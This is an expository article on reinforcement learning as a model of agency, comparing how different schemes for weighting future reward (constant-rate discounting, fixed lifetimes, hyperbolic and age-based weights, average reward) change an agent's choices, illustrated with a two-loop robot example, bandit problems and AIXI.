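# Reinforcement learning as a model of agency: maximising future reward under different weightings of time

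## An agent that chooses actions to collect reward over time

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn how to act from numerical rewards. After each action, the agent's surroundings respond, and part of that response is the reward, a number that measures how good the immediate outcome was. The agent aims to collect high rewards over the long run. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) trace the subject to the early days of cybernetics and to work in statistics, psychology, neuroscience and computer science. They attribute its appeal to the fact that a programmer can train an agent through reward and punishment without specifying how to do the task.

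The same model also serves as a general account of agency, in which an agent is anything that chooses actions to maximise its future reward, though whether every goal fits that form is disputed. The account also needs a rule for weighing rewards at different times against each other, because a small reward now may rule out a large one later, and an agent whose future has no fixed end has infinitely many later moments to consider. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several such rules, and agents that follow different rules can behave differently in the same circumstances.

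### The cycle of action, observation and reward

Agent and environment interact in numbered steps. At step k the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, r(k). Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an agent in state 65, with four possible actions. It takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, receives a reward of -4 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time receives a reward of 5 and moves to state 44. The same action in the same state had two different results because the environment may be random, though in their model the probability of each result stays fixed.

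The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes after each history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the next action. Together, the two rules determine the probability of every possible future. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, calculate it by multiplying the environment's probabilities at each step, given the actions the policy chooses. The expected reward at a later step t is the sum, over all possible histories, of the reward at t multiplied by the probability of that history. If action 2 in state 65 gave a reward of 7 or 5 with equal probability, its expected reward would be 6.

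Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on the whole history. The agent can therefore ignore how it reached the present state, and its policy can be a list with one action per state.

Whether a problem is an MDP depends partly on what the agent can see. Lattimore and Hutter describe a diner who eats either pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes having the same dish two nights in a row. If the state records last night's dish, the problem is an MDP, because tonight's reward depends on that dish and tonight's choice. If the diner has no record of last night, pizza gives a high reward on some evenings and a low one on others, and only the history explains the difference. Treating the entire history as the state turns any history-dependent environment into an MDP, but then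 no state ever recurs, so the agent can't learn from repeated visits.

Many theorems about MDPs also assume, roughly, that the agent can always get back to where it was. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, objects that the real world does not satisfy this condition, because someone who loses an arm, for example, does not get it back. An agent also cannot observe everything that matters. He therefore works with arbitrary environments, and some disagreements between rules for weighting time appear only in such environments.

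### Reward and value

Reward is what the agent receives at a single step, while value is the reward it can expect from that step onwards if it follows a given policy. Value therefore depends partly on the agent's later choices. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Reward and value can rank actions differently when good results take time. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on software for simulating such agents, notes that taking the largest reward at the next step will often lower the total. Games are an extreme case. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) observes that a game-playing program typically receives a reward of 0 for every move until the one that ends the game. Halfway through a game of chess, all the legal moves therefore bring the same reward, and the program can rank them only by value. In a business that counts its profit every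 day, by contrast, nearly every step brings a reward other than 0, and the program has to judge whether today's profit reduces next month's. In an MDP, the value of a state obeys a recursive equation that links it to the value of the states that can follow.

Calculating a policy's value requires the environment's probabilities. An agent that knows them can plan, which means calculating the consequences of each policy without taking a step. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) uses such an agent, called AIμ, where μ stands for the true environment. By definition, AIμ follows a policy with the highest value in μ. No real agent knows an unfamiliar world this well, so AIμ serves mainly as an upper bound on what any agent could achieve. Lamont and colleagues also chose it because they wanted to compare how different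 weightings of time affect behaviour, and an agent with a perfect model makes no mistakes about the world that could distort the comparison.

An agent that does not know the probabilities must act to learn them, or to learn directly which actions work. The standard small example is the bandit problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues describe as a room of gambling machines. Each machine pays 1 or 0 with its own fixed probability, and the agent has a set number of pulls. An agent that knew the probabilities would pull the best machine every time, but one that has to learn them must use some pulls on machines that may turn out to be poor. These experiments are worth more when more pulls remain. How heavily an agent weights the future therefore affects how much it explores, as well as how it uses what it already knows. Regret is the reward the agent gives up by learning as it acts, compared with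 behaving optimally from the start.

Some learning problems can be recast as planning problems. Suppose the gambler begins by treating every payout probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A machine that has paid w times in n pulls will then pay on the next pull with probability (w+1)/(n+2), which is 2/5 for a machine that has paid once in three pulls. If the running counts of pulls and payouts serve as the state, the problem is fully specified and the gambler can solve it by planning. But the number of states grows steeply with each extra machine. In a game of 100 pulls, one machine allows about 5,000 different counts, two machines about 4.6 million and three about 1.7 billion.

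Improving how an agent learns does not determine how it should weigh future reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a theoretical agent, AIξ, that does not know its environment and plans using a weighted mixture of possible environments. The paper calls AIξ's horizon, or how far ahead it adds up reward, the one significant arbitrary choice left in the model.

### Why rewards at different times need weights

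The obvious measure of a policy is the sum of its expected rewards, and for an agent that acts for ever this measure breaks down. Take one policy that earns 1 at every step and another that earns 2:

1, 1, 1, 1, …

2, 2, 2, 2, …

Anyone would prefer a policy that earns a reward of 2 at every step to one that earns 1. After n steps the totals are 2n and n, but over an endless future both are infinite, so an agent that ranks policies by their total reward must rank these two equally. It must also give the same rank to a policy that earns 1 once every thousand steps. Some reward streams have no total. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever without converging.

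Lattimore and Hutter add that a plain sum treats a reward as equally good whenever it arrives, a preference that an agent or its designer may not share. A finite life would keep the sum finite, but a cutoff is also a way of weighting time. An agent that counts every reward up to its thousandth step and none afterwards gives the first thousand steps a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the usual remedy in 1937. In his model of discounted utility, each reward counts with a weight that depends on how long the agent must wait for it. Hutter let the weight depend instead on the date at which the reward arrives, counted from the start of the agent's life, and Lattimore and Hutter later allowed both kinds of dependence at once. The weight then takes two times as inputs: w(k,t) is how much the agent, deciding at time k, counts a reward that arrives at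 time t. The value at time k, in its normalised form, is

V(k) = [ w(k,k)·r(k) + w(k,k+1)·r(k+1) + w(k,k+2)·r(k+2) + … ] / [ w(k,k) + w(k,k+1) + w(k,k+2) + … ]

where each r(t) stands for the expected reward at step t, given the history so far and the policy. The top line is the weighted sum of future rewards and the bottom line is the sum of the weights.

Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't change which policy is best at time k, because it divides every policy's value by the same number. For the same reason, an agent that doubled all its weights would act the same way. The division makes values easier to read by turning them into weighted averages on the same scale as a single reward. A constant stream of 1s has value 1 and a constant stream of 2s has value 2, whatever the weights, so the two streams no longer tie. Hutter defines value this way, and so does *A Model-Free Universal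 AI* (2026), a paper on agents for arbitrary environments that also attaches values to histories rather than to states.

The formula works if the rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite, positive sum. The hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which economists often use to model human impatience, add up to infinity. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising each weight to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and has little effect on behaviour. They also consider keeping every weight at 1 and restricting the environment instead, so that expected rewards shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

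The table gives the weights for the schemes in common use.

| Scheme | Weight w(k,t), for t at or after k | What the designer sets | Sum of the weights from k on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (geometric) | γ^(t−k) | Discount factor γ, between 0 and 1 | 1/(1−γ) |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | Last step m | m−k+1 |
| Moving window | 1 if t−k < h, otherwise 0 | Window length h | h |
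| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+κ(t−k))^β | κ above 0, β above 1 | Finite, and the same for every k |
| Age-based (power) | 1/t^β | β above 1 | About k^(1−β)/(β−1) when k is large |
| Long-run average | Fixed-lifetime weights, with m growing without limit | Nothing | Grows without limit |

Lattimore and Hutter call the moving window a constant horizon, and Kaelbling and colleagues call it receding-horizon control. Many authors write the constant-rate weight as γ^t, which differs from the table's entry by the factor γ^k. All the weights at time k share this factor, so it cancels in the division.

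The long-run average can't be expressed as a fixed list of weights on the steps. With a lifetime of m steps, an agent at step 1 gives each step 1/m of the total weight. As m grows, each step's share shrinks towards 0 while the shares still add up to 1, but no fixed list of weights can be 0 at every step and add up to 1. One therefore has to compute the average for each finite m and then take the limit.

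The hyperbolic and age-based rows show why w must depend on two times. If κ is 1 and both schemes use β = 2, the two formulas are identical for an agent at step 1, because 1+(t−1) = t. Both give a reward ten steps away 1/121 of the weight of an immediate one, so an observer could not tell from an agent's first decision which scheme it was using. At step 101, the hyperbolic agent still gives a reward ten steps away 1/121 of the weight of an immediate one, but the age-based agent gives it 101²/111², or about 83 per cent.

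### The two-loop example

Changing only the weights can change what an agent does. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with a start state that offers three actions. The first leads to a reward of 2 per step after two steps without reward, the second to 10 per step after five, and the third to 11 per step after six. An agent that looks five steps ahead takes the first action, because it collects 6 and the others collect nothing. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 takes the second, because its weighted sum (without the division) is 59.0, compared with 16.2 for the first and 58.5 for the third. An agent that maximises the long-run average takes the third. If the discount factor is lowered to 0.2, the discounting agent takes the first action instead.

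An even simpler example, which Schneckenreither adapted from earlier work by Mahadevan, is enough to compare all the schemes in the table. A robot stands at a starting point from which two loops lead out and back. The short loop, which Schneckenreither calls the printer loop, takes 5 steps and gives a reward of 5 on the last step, as the robot returns. The long loop, called the mail loop, takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 20 on the last step. All other steps give 0. The robot cannot turn round partway, and each time it returns to the start it chooses a loop again, forever. Nothing is random and the robot knows the whole layout, so it only has to plan.

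Schneckenreither gives the mail loop's reward as 10, but this must be a slip for 20. He gives the loop an average of 2 per step, which makes 20 over ten steps, and his calculation of when a discounting agent switches loops is also correct only with 20.

If the robot starts at step 1 and always takes the same loop, its rewards arrive as follows:

| Loop | Steps that pay | Reward each time | Average per step |
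|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5, 10, 15, 20, … | 5 | 1 |
| Long | 10, 20, 30, 40, … | 20 | 2 |

The short loop gives its reward sooner, but the long loop gives four times as much and takes twice as long. In ten steps from the start, the robot can collect 10 by going round the short loop twice or 20 by going round the long loop once. Comparing immediate rewards doesn't help it choose, because the first step of either loop gives 0. Comparing the plain sums of reward over an endless future doesn't help either, because both are infinite.

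As an MDP, the example has 14 states: the start, four more on the short loop and nine more on the long one. The robot has a choice only at the start, so a policy that depends only on the current state must always take the same loop. A policy that also depends on the history can switch, for instance by taking the short loop twice and the long loop from then on. This difference matters when the weights change with the agent's age or the time it has left. For each weighting scheme, the question is which loop the robot takes from the start and whether it would choose the same one on its next return.

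## Discounting at a constant rate

Most reinforcement learning discounts at a constant rate, multiplying a reward's weight by the same discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 at the next step and 8.1 one step after that. The designer sets only one number. If no reward exceeds R, the weighted sum of an endless stream cannot exceed R/(1−γ), so every policy has a finite value. A plan that is best now remains best later. An equation that a computer can solve relates the value of each state to the values of the states that follow it.

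### Samuelson's model

In Samuelson's 1937 model, which Fievet (2021) reconstructs in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, a person receives a sum of money and spends it over a period. The person's satisfaction at each moment depends only on spending at that moment. The person discounts future satisfaction at a constant rate π and chooses the spending plan with the highest discounted total. Time is continuous in the model, so the weight on a moment t years away is e^(−πt). In yearly steps, this is the constant-rate scheme with γ = e^(−π), so a rate of 5 per cent a year makes γ about 0.951.

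Fievet shows that Samuelson was mainly trying to measure utility and used choice over time to do it. Money that a person has not yet spent earns interest. If the interest rate is higher than the person's discount rate, π, waiting is worthwhile and spending rises over the period; if it is lower, spending falls. An experimenter could therefore find π by varying the interest rate until spending stayed level. On this account, the discount rate is a fact about a person that someone else could measure.

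He made the rate constant "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. But he noticed that, under this formula, someone who reconsiders at every moment, discounting from that moment, will still spend exactly as planned at the start.

At time k, a reward at time t has the weight γ^(t−k), and one step later it has the weight γ^(t−k−1). All the remaining weights have grown by the same factor, 1/γ, so the ratios between them don't change, and neither does the agent's ranking of the plans still open to it. Fievet's example is a person who is indifferent between 1000 euros today and 1100 euros in a year. At a constant rate, the same person is indifferent between 1000 euros in five years and 1100 in six, and will still be indifferent when the five years are up. Among weights that depend only on delay, only those with a constant rate guarantee that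 the ranking won't change as time passes, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955.

### Koopmans's axioms

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the scheme a deeper justification in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). Without explicitly assuming a preference for having things early, he proved that a few simple postulates about preferences over endless programmes of consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* traces his axiomatic method to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had derived expected-utility maximisation from conditions on preferences between lotteries.

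The original analysis had technical flaws. Koopmans applied his axioms to every conceivable programme, which unintentionally required utility to have an upper and a lower limit. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired the theorem by ranking only programmes with a finite discounted total. The table gives their conditions for streams of rewards instead of consumption.

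| Condition | What it requires | An agent it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ordering | The agent can rank any two streams, and its rankings never run in a circle | One that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Sensitivity | Some change to the first step alone makes a stream better or worse | One that looks only at the long-run average |
| Independence | Trade-offs between the first two steps do not depend on what comes later | A diner whose choice between pizza tonight and pizza tomorrow depends on the menu for the day after |
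| Stationarity | Putting the same first step in front of two streams, and so delaying both by one step, does not change their order | One that prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 31 days to one in 30 |
| Continuity | Tiny changes to the rewards cannot make a stream jump in the ranking | One for which any gain at the first step, however small, outweighs every gain at the second |
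| Constant equivalent | Every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream | One that ranks some stream above every constant stream |
| Tail robustness | If a stream is better than a constant one, it is still better when that constant replaces everything after some distant step | One that looks only at the long-run average |

Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies all of these conditions if and only if it ranks streams by a discounted sum of utilities, with a constant discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent's preferences determine the factor uniquely.

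Stationarity makes the discount rate constant. An agent that ranks reward streams by a weighted sum gives weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on to successive steps. If two streams are each delayed by one step and preceded by the same reward, that reward does not affect the comparison, and the weights on the rest become w₂, w₃, w₄ and so on. Stationarity requires the ranking to stay the same for every pair of streams, which is possible only if the new list of weights is a multiple of the old one. So w₂/w₁ = w₃/w₂ = w₄/w₃, and this common ratio is γ. If γ were 1 or more, a constant stream of positive rewards would have an infinite total, so γ must be below 1. The agent's impatience therefore follows from stationarity and the need for finite totals, without being assumed.

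Four of the other schemes in the table of weights break stationarity: the fixed lifetime, the moving window, the hyperbolic weights and the age-based weights. With a fixed lifetime, for example, a reward at the agent's last step counts, but delaying it by one step reduces its weight to zero. The long-run average satisfies stationarity but breaks sensitivity, because no change to a single step can alter it.

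Sensitivity also has an ethical reading when the steps are generations and the agent is a social planner. HET Website describes a planner who could starve one generation to death in exchange for minuscule gains to every later generation. If infinitely many generations count equally, the gains add up to infinity, however small they are, and outweigh the loss. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a loss of 1 now is worth accepting only if every later generation gains more than about 0.0101. The same discounting makes a disaster a thousand generations away count for less than one twenty-thousandth as much as the same disaster today, and HET Website accepts that a planner could use discounting to excuse environmental damage that comes very late.

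Stationarity, which is easily confused with time consistency, compares rankings that an agent makes at a single moment, while time consistency compares what the agent plans now with what it will prefer later. An agent that applies the same weights to the same delays throughout its life has either both properties or neither. An age-based agent violates stationarity but still keeps to its plans. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) makes time consistency a separate axiom, which requires the agent to rank plans for the next step the same way before and after it takes the present action.

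Independence is a stronger condition on streams of meals than on streams of rewards. Lattimore and Hutter's diner dislikes repeating a dish, so the diner's preferences violate independence if the stream is a list of dishes. They can satisfy it if the stream is a list of rewards that already reflect the dislike, but then the theorem applies only if someone has already found rewards that capture everything the agent cares about.

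Koopmans's theorem also concerns streams whose contents are certain, whereas a reinforcement learning agent chooses between policies with uncertain results. Epstein (1983) extended the postulates to uncertain streams and obtained stronger results on impatience. Pitis nevertheless found no study that derives the standard MDP, with its rewards and fixed γ, directly from axioms as a general model of rational preference.

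### The Bellman equation

A constant rate also makes problems much easier to solve. This part of the argument uses the plain weighted sum, without dividing by the total weight 1/(1−γ). Taking the factor γ out of every term after the first gives

V(k) = r(k) + γ·r(k+1) + γ²·r(k+2) + …

V(k) = r(k) + γ·[ r(k+1) + γ·r(k+2) + … ]

V(k) = r(k) + γ·V(k+1)

The bracket in the second line is the value the agent will calculate at the next step, because the weights inside it start again at 1, γ, γ² and so on. With hyperbolic weights, the weights in the corresponding bracket would differ from the ones the agent will use at that step.

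In an MDP, the value of following a fixed policy that looks only at the present state depends only on that state. If the policy takes action a in state s, the value of s is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the best possible behaviour, the agent takes whichever action makes this sum largest:

V*(s) = the largest, over actions a, of [ r(s,a) + γ · (expected V* of the next state) ]

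This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It replaces a search over endless plans with one equation per state. But the unknown values appear on both sides, so it isn't obvious that a solution exists or how to find one.

The usual method starts by guessing any number for each state. A sweep then replaces every number with the right-hand side of the equation, calculated from the old numbers. Applying one sweep to each of two guesses that differ by at most d in any state shows what a sweep does.

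1. For a given state and action, the immediate reward is the same in both calculations. They can differ only in the expected value of the next state.
2. That expected value is an average of the old numbers, weighted by probability. If the old numbers differ by at most d, so do their averages.
3. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γd.
4. Each calculation then takes the largest result over all actions. If two lists differ by at most γd in every entry, their largest entries also differ by at most γd.

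One sweep therefore shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses to at most γ times its former size, which makes the update a contraction. If the first sweep changes a guess by at most d, the second changes it by at most γd, the third by at most γ²d, and so on. Since γ is below 1, these changes have a finite sum, so the guesses converge to a solution of the equation. This solution is the only one, because a sweep leaves any solution unchanged. Two solutions a distance D apart would still be D apart after a sweep, but the sweep must also reduce that distance to at most γD, so D must be 0.

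The same argument, applied to a guess and the true values, shows that after n sweeps the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error. If the rewards lie between 0 and R and the first guess is 0 everywhere, the error after n sweeps is at most γⁿ·R/(1−γ). In the two-loop example with γ = 0.9, the largest true value is about 30.7, in the state just before the long loop's reward. Starting from zeros, 77 sweeps are enough to bring every error below 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the largest value is about 209, and guaranteeing the same accuracy takes 990 sweeps.

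Once the true values are known, the best policy is to take, in each state, an action that maximises the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. With finitely many actions, at least one such action exists, and if there are several, any will do. Choosing one for each state gives a stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. The policy's value and V* both satisfy the Bellman equation for that policy. A fixed policy's sweep is also a contraction, so this equation has only one solution, and the policy's value must equal V* in every state.

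No other policy can do better, even one that uses the whole history. By the Bellman equation, whatever action the agent takes in state s, the expected reward plus γ times the expected V* of the next state is at most V*(s). Applying this inequality n times shows that the expected discounted reward from the first n steps, plus γⁿ times the expected V* of the state reached, is at most V*(s). As n grows, the last term goes to zero. So V*(s) is an upper limit on the expected discounted reward any policy can collect from s, and the stationary policy reaches this limit from every state.

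### Which loop the robot takes

In the two-loop example, this result means that one of the two stationary policies must be best for a robot that discounts at a constant rate, so the robot doesn't need to consider switching between loops based on its history.

The short loop gives a reward of 5 at step 5, which has the weight γ⁴, and each later reward has γ⁵ times the weight of the one before. The long loop gives a reward of 20 at step 10, which has the weight γ⁹, and then repeats every ten steps.

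Short loop: 5γ⁴ + 5γ⁹ + 5γ¹⁴ + … = 5γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁵)

Long loop: 20γ⁹ + 20γ¹⁹ + 20γ²⁹ + … = 20γ⁹ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

Since 1 − γ¹⁰ = (1 − γ⁵)(1 + γ⁵), the long loop has the higher discounted value when 4γ⁵ > 1 + γ⁵, that is, when γ⁵ > 1/3. The threshold for γ is about 0.803, which Schneckenreither gives as a correction to Mahadevan's figure of 0.75.

Comparing the two loops over ten steps gives the same threshold. The long loop gives a reward of 20 at step ten, while the short loop gives 5 at step five and another 5 at step ten. Under the robot's discounting, the reward at step five is worth 5/γ⁵ at step ten. The loops are therefore equally good when 5/γ⁵ + 5 = 20, which means γ⁵ = 1/3.

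The discount factor γ also determines the agent's effective horizon, the number of steps ahead beyond which at most half of the total weight remains. The weights from h steps ahead onwards add up to γʰ/(1−γ), or a fraction γʰ of the total. This fraction falls to one half when h is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). Because γʰ doesn't depend on the date, the agent looks equally far ahead throughout its life.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Value of short loop | Value of long loop | Choice |
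|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.44 | 0.83 | Short |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 11.9 | Long |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 31.4 | Long |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 98.0 | 191.1 | Long |

The horizon is only a rough guide to behaviour. At the threshold γ, it is about 3.2 steps, shorter than either loop, yet a robot with a slightly higher γ takes a loop that gives no reward until step 10. Half of the robot's weight lies on steps where neither loop gives a reward, so that half doesn't affect the choice. Hutter allows for some imprecision when he says that an agent with γ = 0.95 won't plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

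If the numbers all start at zero, the number at a state after n sweeps is the best discounted reward the robot can collect from there in n steps. With γ = 0.9, the number at the start is 3.28 after five sweeps, because only the short loop gives a reward within five steps. After ten sweeps it is 7.75, from the long loop, and further sweeps never reverse the choice. The robot also takes the long loop each time it returns to the start, since the state and the weights are the same.

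### Tasks that need more patience

Whatever γ the designer picks, some task needs a longer horizon. Hutter notes that an effective horizon of 5 is enough for noughts and crosses but much too short for chess. Lengthening the two loops proves the general claim. If the short loop takes L steps and the long one 2L, with the same rewards as before, the long loop has the higher discounted value only when γ to the power L exceeds 1/3. A robot with γ = 0.99 therefore chooses the long loop when the short one takes 109 steps, but switches to the short loop when it takes 110. With γ = 0.999, the switch comes at 1,099 steps. The long loop yields twice as much reward per step in every case. Schneckenreither reports that Mahadevan called discounting unsafe because it encourages an agent to put short-term gains ahead of long-term ones.

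Designers usually respond by setting γ close to 1, often at 0.99. This increases computing time, as in the rise from 77 sweeps to 990, and makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart. In one of Schneckenreither's examples, an agent can collect a reward of 2 either at once or one step later. With γ = 0.99, the two actions have values of 100.502 and 100.482. The difference is about 0.02 per cent, so a learning agent whose estimates are slightly off can easily prefer the worse action. The designer also cannot start with a low γ and raise it as the agent gets older because, as Hutter points out, the agent would then abandon plans it had made earlier.

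Discounting at a constant rate has a different weakness in the bandit problem. A Bayes-optimal player maximises expected discounted reward given its beliefs about the machines, taking into account how each pull would change those beliefs. Hutter cites results showing that for any γ below 1, such a player can get stuck on an inferior machine forever.

For example, a player chooses between two machines at each step. Machine A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.6. Machine B pays 1 either every time or never, and the player thinks there is a one in ten chance that it pays every time. A single pull of B would settle the question, but its expected payout is 0.1 instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.5. If B always pays, the player gains an average of 0.4 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the later steps have a total weight of 9, so the discounted gain is 3.6, or 0.36 after multiplying by the one in ten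 chance. This is less than 0.5, so the player pulls A. Pulling A gives it no new information about B, so it makes the same choice at every later step, even if B would pay 0.4 more per step on average.

With γ = 0.95, the expected gain rises to 0.76 and the player tries B. But if A pays a little more often, the player again sticks with A. Even at γ = 0.99, this happens when A pays with probability 0.95, because trying B gives up 0.85 in expected immediate reward for an expected gain of only about 0.50. As long as γ is below 1, the total weight on the future is finite, so the player will give up only a limited amount of reward for information.

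Defenders of a constant rate can answer that neither agent has made a mistake by its own standard. An agent that discounts prefers reward sooner, and it would be odd to fault it for acting on that preference. There may also be a good reason for the preference. Suppose the robot's rewards are sums of money and its owner can reinvest them at 25 per cent per step, which corresponds to γ = 0.8. Over ten steps, the long loop brings in 20. The short loop brings in 5 at step 5, which grows to 15.26 by step 10. It then brings in another 5, for a total of 20.26. The owner ends up richer with the short loop, although it collects half as much reward.

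γ can also stand for a risk that the process will stop. If the casino closes after each pull with a probability of one in ten, the gambler can expect nine more pulls after the present one, and 0.36 is then exactly what he should expect to gain from trying machine B, with no impatience involved.

How far this answer succeeds depends on how γ was chosen. A designer could look up or estimate an interest rate or a risk of closure, and Samuelson's experiment would measure a person's impatience. Schneckenreither observes that reinforcement learning usually discounts for another reason, to keep infinite sums finite, and argues that the real aim in almost all decision problems is to perform well over a long time. If a designer set γ to 0.99 merely by convention, the robot that takes the 110-step loop isn't acting on anyone's preference or allowing for any real risk, and its owner could reasonably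 complain.

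## Counting all reward equally within a lifetime

A robot with a known lifetime does not need a discount. If its owner will switch it off after 1,000 steps, its total reward is finite, and it can maximise that total. Hutter calls the total the simplest reasonable measure of performance. This way of counting reward is the fixed-lifetime scheme in the table of weights. Its only parameter, the last step m, comes from the agent's circumstances, whereas γ is often chosen by convention.

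The agent also keeps to its plans, because each remaining step always has a weight of 1 and time only removes steps that are over. An agent that always looks ten steps ahead, by contrast, can keep changing its plans. The effective horizon is half the remaining life: 50 steps for an agent with 100 left and 5 for an agent with ten left.

### Working backwards from the end

An agent that discounts at a constant rate faces the same problem every time it returns to a state. With a fixed lifetime the problem changes, because fewer steps remain. The agent can solve all these problems by backward induction, which starts at the end of its life:

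1. After the last step there is no more reward, so every state has value 0.
2. With one step left, the agent takes the action with the largest expected immediate reward.
3. With two steps left, it adds to each action's immediate reward the expected value of the next state with one step left, which it has just calculated. It takes the action with the largest sum.
4. It continues in this way until it reaches the present.

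If V(s,n) is the best expected total from state s with n steps left, then V(s,0) = 0 and

V(s,n) = the largest, over actions a, of [ r(s,a) + (expected V of the next state with n−1 steps left) ]

This is the sweep that solves the Bellman equation, with γ set to 1 and every starting guess set to 0. It stops after n rounds with exact values, so it doesn't need a discount to converge.

In the two-loop example, let F(n) be the most the robot can collect from the start with n steps left. It is 0 when n is less than 5, because the robot can't finish either loop. After that,

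F(n) = max( 5 + F(n−5), 20 + F(n−10) )

where the second option is available only if n is at least 10.

| Steps left | Best total if the short loop comes first | Best total if the long loop comes first | F(n) | First loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Short |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | Long |
| 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 | Either |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | Long |
| 25 | 45 | 45 | 45 | Either |

With 15 steps left, the robot's best plan is to take one long loop and one short loop, for a total reward of 25. Three short loops bring only 15, and repeating the long loop brings only 20 because the robot's life ends partway round the second one. The robot therefore has to know the time as well as its location. If it takes the long loop first, it plans to take the short one next, and it still prefers the short one when five steps are left.

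The time left also determines whether an experiment is worthwhile. In the earlier choice between machine A, whose odds are known, and machine B, which pays either always or never, testing B gives up 0.5 in expected immediate reward and adds an expected 0.04 to each later pull. A gambler who counts all pulls equally should therefore test B only if at least 14 pulls remain. If A pays with probability 0.95, the threshold rises to 172 pulls, and for any probability below 1 there is a lifetime long enough to make testing B worthwhile.

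### AIXI with a fixed lifetime

The robot and the gambler both know their problem's rules. AIXI, another name for the agent AIξ in Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, applies backward induction when the rules are unknown. Its mixture of possible environments, ξ, covers all the computable ones and favours those that are simple: each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment roughly halves its weight. For a history h that is shorter than the lifetime m, the value is

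V(h) = the largest, over actions a, of the sum over responses e of [ r + V(h followed by a and e) ] · ξ(e given h and a)

where r is the reward contained in e. Once the history is m cycles long, V(h) is 0. AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum, observes the response and calculates again.

Because its state is the whole history, the agent has to work through a tree of possible futures. With two actions and two possible responses each cycle, a lifetime of 15 cycles has 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, possible histories. By comparison, the robot's 14 locations and 15 possible values of the time left make only 210 combinations. AIXI can't run on a computer anyway, because no program can calculate ξ exactly.

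The lifetime Hutter had in mind was about 2³² cycles, or 4.3 billion, which is still far too short for the agent to meet every possible input. He was unsure whether the exact figure is unimportant as long as it is very large, or central to how any such agent plans. But he showed that if life consists of independent episodes, such as separate games of chess, and none is longer than L cycles, then an agent that looks at least L cycles ahead acts the same way however much further it looks. The two loops are not independent in this sense, because a robot that takes the long loop has five fewer steps for everything else.

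### Leaving time preference to the environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drop both the discount and the lifetime. They wanted to measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A discount factor γ would have given them a different measure for each value of γ.

They observe that a discount keeps the total reward finite and expresses a preference about when rewards should arrive. Their alternative does both by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy is then the expected undiscounted sum of its rewards over an endless future, and any preference for early reward is already included in the rewards themselves.

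One of their examples is a playground slide. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle and receives 2^(−(k+1)). Over the two cycles, climbing brings more than five times as much reward as resting. The agent counts all rewards equally, but it still loses reward by waiting, because the available rewards halve with every cycle.

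The two-loop example violates the bound because its rewards never stop. A designer could fix this by multiplying the reward at step t by 0.9^(t−1)/12. The long loop would then give a total reward of about 0.99 and the short loop about 0.67, and a robot that adds up its rewards would make the same choice as one that discounts with γ = 0.9.

Rewards can also express preferences that a list of weights can't. The designer could let the long loop's reward shrink faster than the short loop's, or let both shrink only after some event. Lattimore and Hutter find the approach elegant for this reason, and add that the environment can capture the risk that comes with waiting. But they note that the designer loses an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted the agent is. With discounting, the designer can make a robot more patient by changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99, but under the bounded-total scheme the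 designer has to rewrite the rewards.

One objection to the bound is that nothing about the universe guarantees it. Legg and Hutter reply that rewards don't come directly from the universe. A goal system has to interpret the universe's state as good or bad for the agent, as pain does in humans, and the bound is a condition on that system. This is a fair answer for a theoretical measure, but they also suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to enforce the bound. A designer who follows this suggestion still has to choose a discount, which is now part of the goal system.

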